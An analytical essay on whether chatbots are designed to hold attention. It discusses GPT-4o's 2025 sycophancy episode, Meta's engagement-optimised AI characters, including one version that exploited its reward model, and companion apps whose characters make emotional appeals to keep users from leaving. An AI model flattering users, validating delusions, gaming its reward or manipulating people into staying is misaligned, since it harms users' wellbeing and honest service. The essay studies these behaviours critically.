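Return visits are a common measure of engagement, so OpenAI has ruled out only part of what critics of the platforms object to. Return visits are still probably a better sign of value than long sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who can foresee that a visit will leave her worse off doesn't open the app. But the measure would fail for the history student, who might come back every night for a summary, satisfied, and learn very little history.

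The company has also set usage targets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI declared a "Code Orange" in 2025 and aimed for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed an internal target of reaching one billion weekly users by the same date. These targets show that OpenAI cares how often people use ChatGPT, but they don't prove that engineers made it harder to leave, because a company can also pursue such targets by making its chatbot faster or more accurate.

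Some users think they see signs in their conversations that AI products are built to hold attention. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), one participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the European think tank CFG, also observes that suggested prompts and follow-up questions make it easier to continue. But these features hold attention less strongly than autoplay, because nothing more happens until the user replies. A follow-up question could also be the most useful part of an exchange, for example if it asked a student which cause of a war she found most convincing.

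*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants, uses a judge to look for tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage a return visit beyond what the user wanted. Examples include withholding information as a cliffhanger, mentioning how long the user has been away, and asking the user to try something and report back. The evaluation makes an exception for users who explicitly ask for a chatty companion. This is a sensible way to find suspicious replies, but the judge can't tell from reading them whether they keep anyone talking.

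### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot can learn to please people in ways that are bad for them even if nobody tries to maximise the time they spend using it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The score usually combines several signals, and the result depends heavily on how they are weighted.

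Suppose an honest reply to a weak essay scores 9 for quality and 6 for user approval, and a flattering reply scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. If quality counts for 70% of the total and approval for 30%, the honest reply scores higher, 8.1 to 6.9. If quality counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.8 to 7.2. Giving more weight to user approval is enough to favor the flattering reply, even if nobody adds a reward for flattery.

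Something similar happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

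Before the update's release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

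In the New York Times account, return visits played a larger part in this decision. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. If so, a measure of engagement helped get the update released despite those concerns, although nobody had set out to make the model flattering. OpenAI took people's approval, and perhaps their return visits, as evidence that the model was good for them.

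*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes people who came to believe that they were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that the newspaper identified nearly 50 mental health crises, including nine people who went to hospital and three who died. These cases are serious, but they can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened without a chatbot. Flattery could plausibly harm learning too, since a student who hears that her weak summary is excellent has no reason to revise it, but the GPT-4o episode didn't test that.

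Newer models flatter less by at least one measure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Milder forms of agreement seem more persistent. CFG cites tests in which leading models affirmed users' feelings and judgements about 45% more often than humans did in similar situations. The gap was about the same when human judges considered the user's behaviour inappropriate. Models also agreed more when they had more information about the user, so a memory feature that makes a chatbot more helpful could also make it less critical.

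### Meta's AI characters

Meta's social chatbots are a much clearer case of engagement optimisation. On Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, people can create AI characters and chat with them for entertainment or company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta improved the underlying model over 15 versions. It contrasts Meta's social models with models built for practical use, and says Meta's are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

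Engineers can't calculate how a change in wording will affect a person's use of an app a week later, so Meta trained its character model using other measures of engagement. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Other models learned from real conversations to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions to decide which replies the character model should learn from. It then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week.

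Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased use. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in activity among those who used them at all. By comparison, better recommendations at Netflix raised viewing by 0.37%. The comparison makes Meta's gains look more impressive than they are, because Netflix had already been refining its system for many years, but it suggests that the wording of a chatbot's replies can greatly affect how much people use it.

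Some of the increase may have come from a better product. The share of replies that followed a character's instructions rose from 59% to 85% over the project, and people will naturally talk longer to a character that stays in role. In terms of the two-selves model, Meta may have raised the value of each message, made the next one harder to resist, or both, and a week of usage data would look the same in each case.

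The one failure was the twelfth version, which scored unusually well with the model that predicted preferences, but its users chatted 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the predictions, and they limited how high those scores should go to avoid raising the score without raising engagement. They also checked the model for safety and privacy, but they still defined success as more use, and the A/B tests did not measure whether people were glad of the extra time.

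### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell a continuing friendship or romance with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four messages, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

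In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving. These replies suggested that she was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, or described the character physically holding her back. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It promotes wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

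De Freitas and colleagues see this as support for the idea that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour. It offers some support, but Flourish is only one app, and the differences among the other five don't closely match their business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet their rates were the two highest and the lowest of the five. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character such as a jealous vampire may object to a goodbye because the role calls for it. The audit shows that the appeals are common, but not that companies put them there on purpose.

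The researchers then tested whether the appeals work in an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four appeals also worked, but less well. The weakest, in which the chatbot pleaded that it existed only for the user, kept people for 42 seconds.

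The strongest appeal multiplied the number of messages by almost 16 but added only 82 seconds. A person would have to say goodbye about fifteen times a day to lose the 21 minutes that autoplay added to Netflix viewing. Most conversations also don't include a goodbye. Users said it in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and 12% on Flourish. If users of the five apps said it at similar rates, an appeal would follow in only about 4% to 9% of conversations. Appeals would be more common in long conversations, where people say goodbye more often.

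In the experiment, curiosity kept people talking when the chatbot hinted at one more thing, and the other appeals drew more messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 of the conversations that continued, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. This is good evidence of people using a product against their own wishes, which the design argument depends on. However, participants were paid, had first used the chatbot that day, and said goodbye because they were told to. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that relies on these tactics may lose customers.

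Companion apps have other ways to bring people back. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of several of them, found that Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on dialogue, which the paper treats as one way companies make money from users' wish to keep talking. The notifications are the feature most likely to affect concentration, because they interrupt a student's reading just as messages from classmates do.

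*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied chat logs from people who had become caught up in delusions. It found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. The romance may not have prolonged them, because someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely to turn it romantic.

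### Lawsuits and the failure of Character.AI

The best-known lawsuit over a companion app concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive use of a Character.AI chatbot. CFG reports that the legal filings describe his growing emotional dependence and withdrawal from the people around him. In separate suits against OpenAI, families allege that ChatGPT isolated vulnerable teenagers and validated suicidal thoughts. These filings give only the plaintiffs' account. Like the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube, the cases concern mental health rather than attention.

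Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will keep running. The bankruptcy shows that long conversations don't guarantee a profitable business. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of games but still lose a large share of their users over time. The bankruptcy doesn't establish that the design was harmful, since a company can fail because of legal costs, competition or an expensive product.

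### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, ran the main randomised trial of how chatbot use affects people over several weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

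The engaging voice is the part of the trial most relevant to the design argument, because it changed one feature without changing the model. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that it did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign anyone to longer use, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. Unexpectedly, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence, while impersonal ones tended to increase dependence among heavy users.

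All four main outcomes came from questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, not from tests of attention or reasoning. The same is true of the later trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness. *Playing Games with My Heart* also cites research by Kirk and colleagues in which relationship-seeking AI increased people's distress at separation from it. If that result holds up, a chatbot's personality can affect attachment, even though an engaging voice did not in the MIT trial.

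Few people may be at risk of becoming dependent on a general assistant. In a companion study, OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found signs of emotional engagement in only a small minority. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group devoted a large share of their use to such conversations. An average across all users could therefore hide serious dependence in a few people.

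### Video feeds and personal agents

AI video feeds copy social media most directly. OpenAI's Sora app and Meta's Vibes, both launched in September 2025, offered scrolling feeds of short AI-generated clips that people could react to and make their own versions of. OpenAI said at launch it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent. Jim Louderback, a newsletter editor quoted by Digiday, saw in Sora the influence of Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who had earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed. His remark is an opinion about her career, not evidence of how the app ranked its clips.

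It makes little difference to the student whether a camera or a model produced the clips that took up her twenty minutes. The experiments on short videos should apply to these feeds about as well as they apply to TikTok. A company could also apply Meta's method for characters to video, by training a model to make clips that people don't scroll past.

It is harder to say whether personal agents are built to hold attention. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots, now open to subscribers on the $20 plan, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts that the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up in its first month and a half, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

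An ordinary chatbot waits for a question, but an agent that acts without being asked can also contact the user, as a platform does when it sends a notification. It could reduce distraction by dealing with routine email while a student reads, or increase it by asking her to approve each reply. The trial that delivered notifications three times a day suggests that the timing of such requests might matter. People can also use agents to offload remembering, planning and deciding what to buy, as well as writing. That may be as harmless as using a shopping list, unless the student is supposed to be learning the task.

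### Where each mechanism is present

| Product | Platform mechanism | Cognitive offloading | What the evidence mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model inside a work or coding tool | Little sign of it | Yes | Unaided performance and learning |
| General assistant such as ChatGPT | Partly, through return visits and user approval | Yes | Learning, and separately loneliness and dependence |
| Meta's AI characters | Yes, by Meta's own account | Little | Amount of use |
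| Companion apps | Yes, in appeals to stay and frequent notifications | Little | Continued chatting, attachment and mood |
| AI video feeds | Yes, in the scrolling feed | Little | Effects of ordinary short videos |
| Proactive personal agents | Possibly, since they can start an exchange | Yes | Very little so far |

The original argument that platforms are designed to hold attention also fits AI characters, companions and video feeds. But the research on characters and companions is about use and attachment, so it doesn't show that they weaken concentration. The evidence on how AI affects thinking comes almost entirely from assistants and coding tools, where the maker's wish to increase use is weakest or hardest to establish.

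General assistants and agents are the products most likely to combine the two mechanisms. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to bring the history student back every evening, ChatGPT might do this most easily by writing her summaries quickly and praising her questions. She would return because it saved her effort, and she would miss some practice each time.
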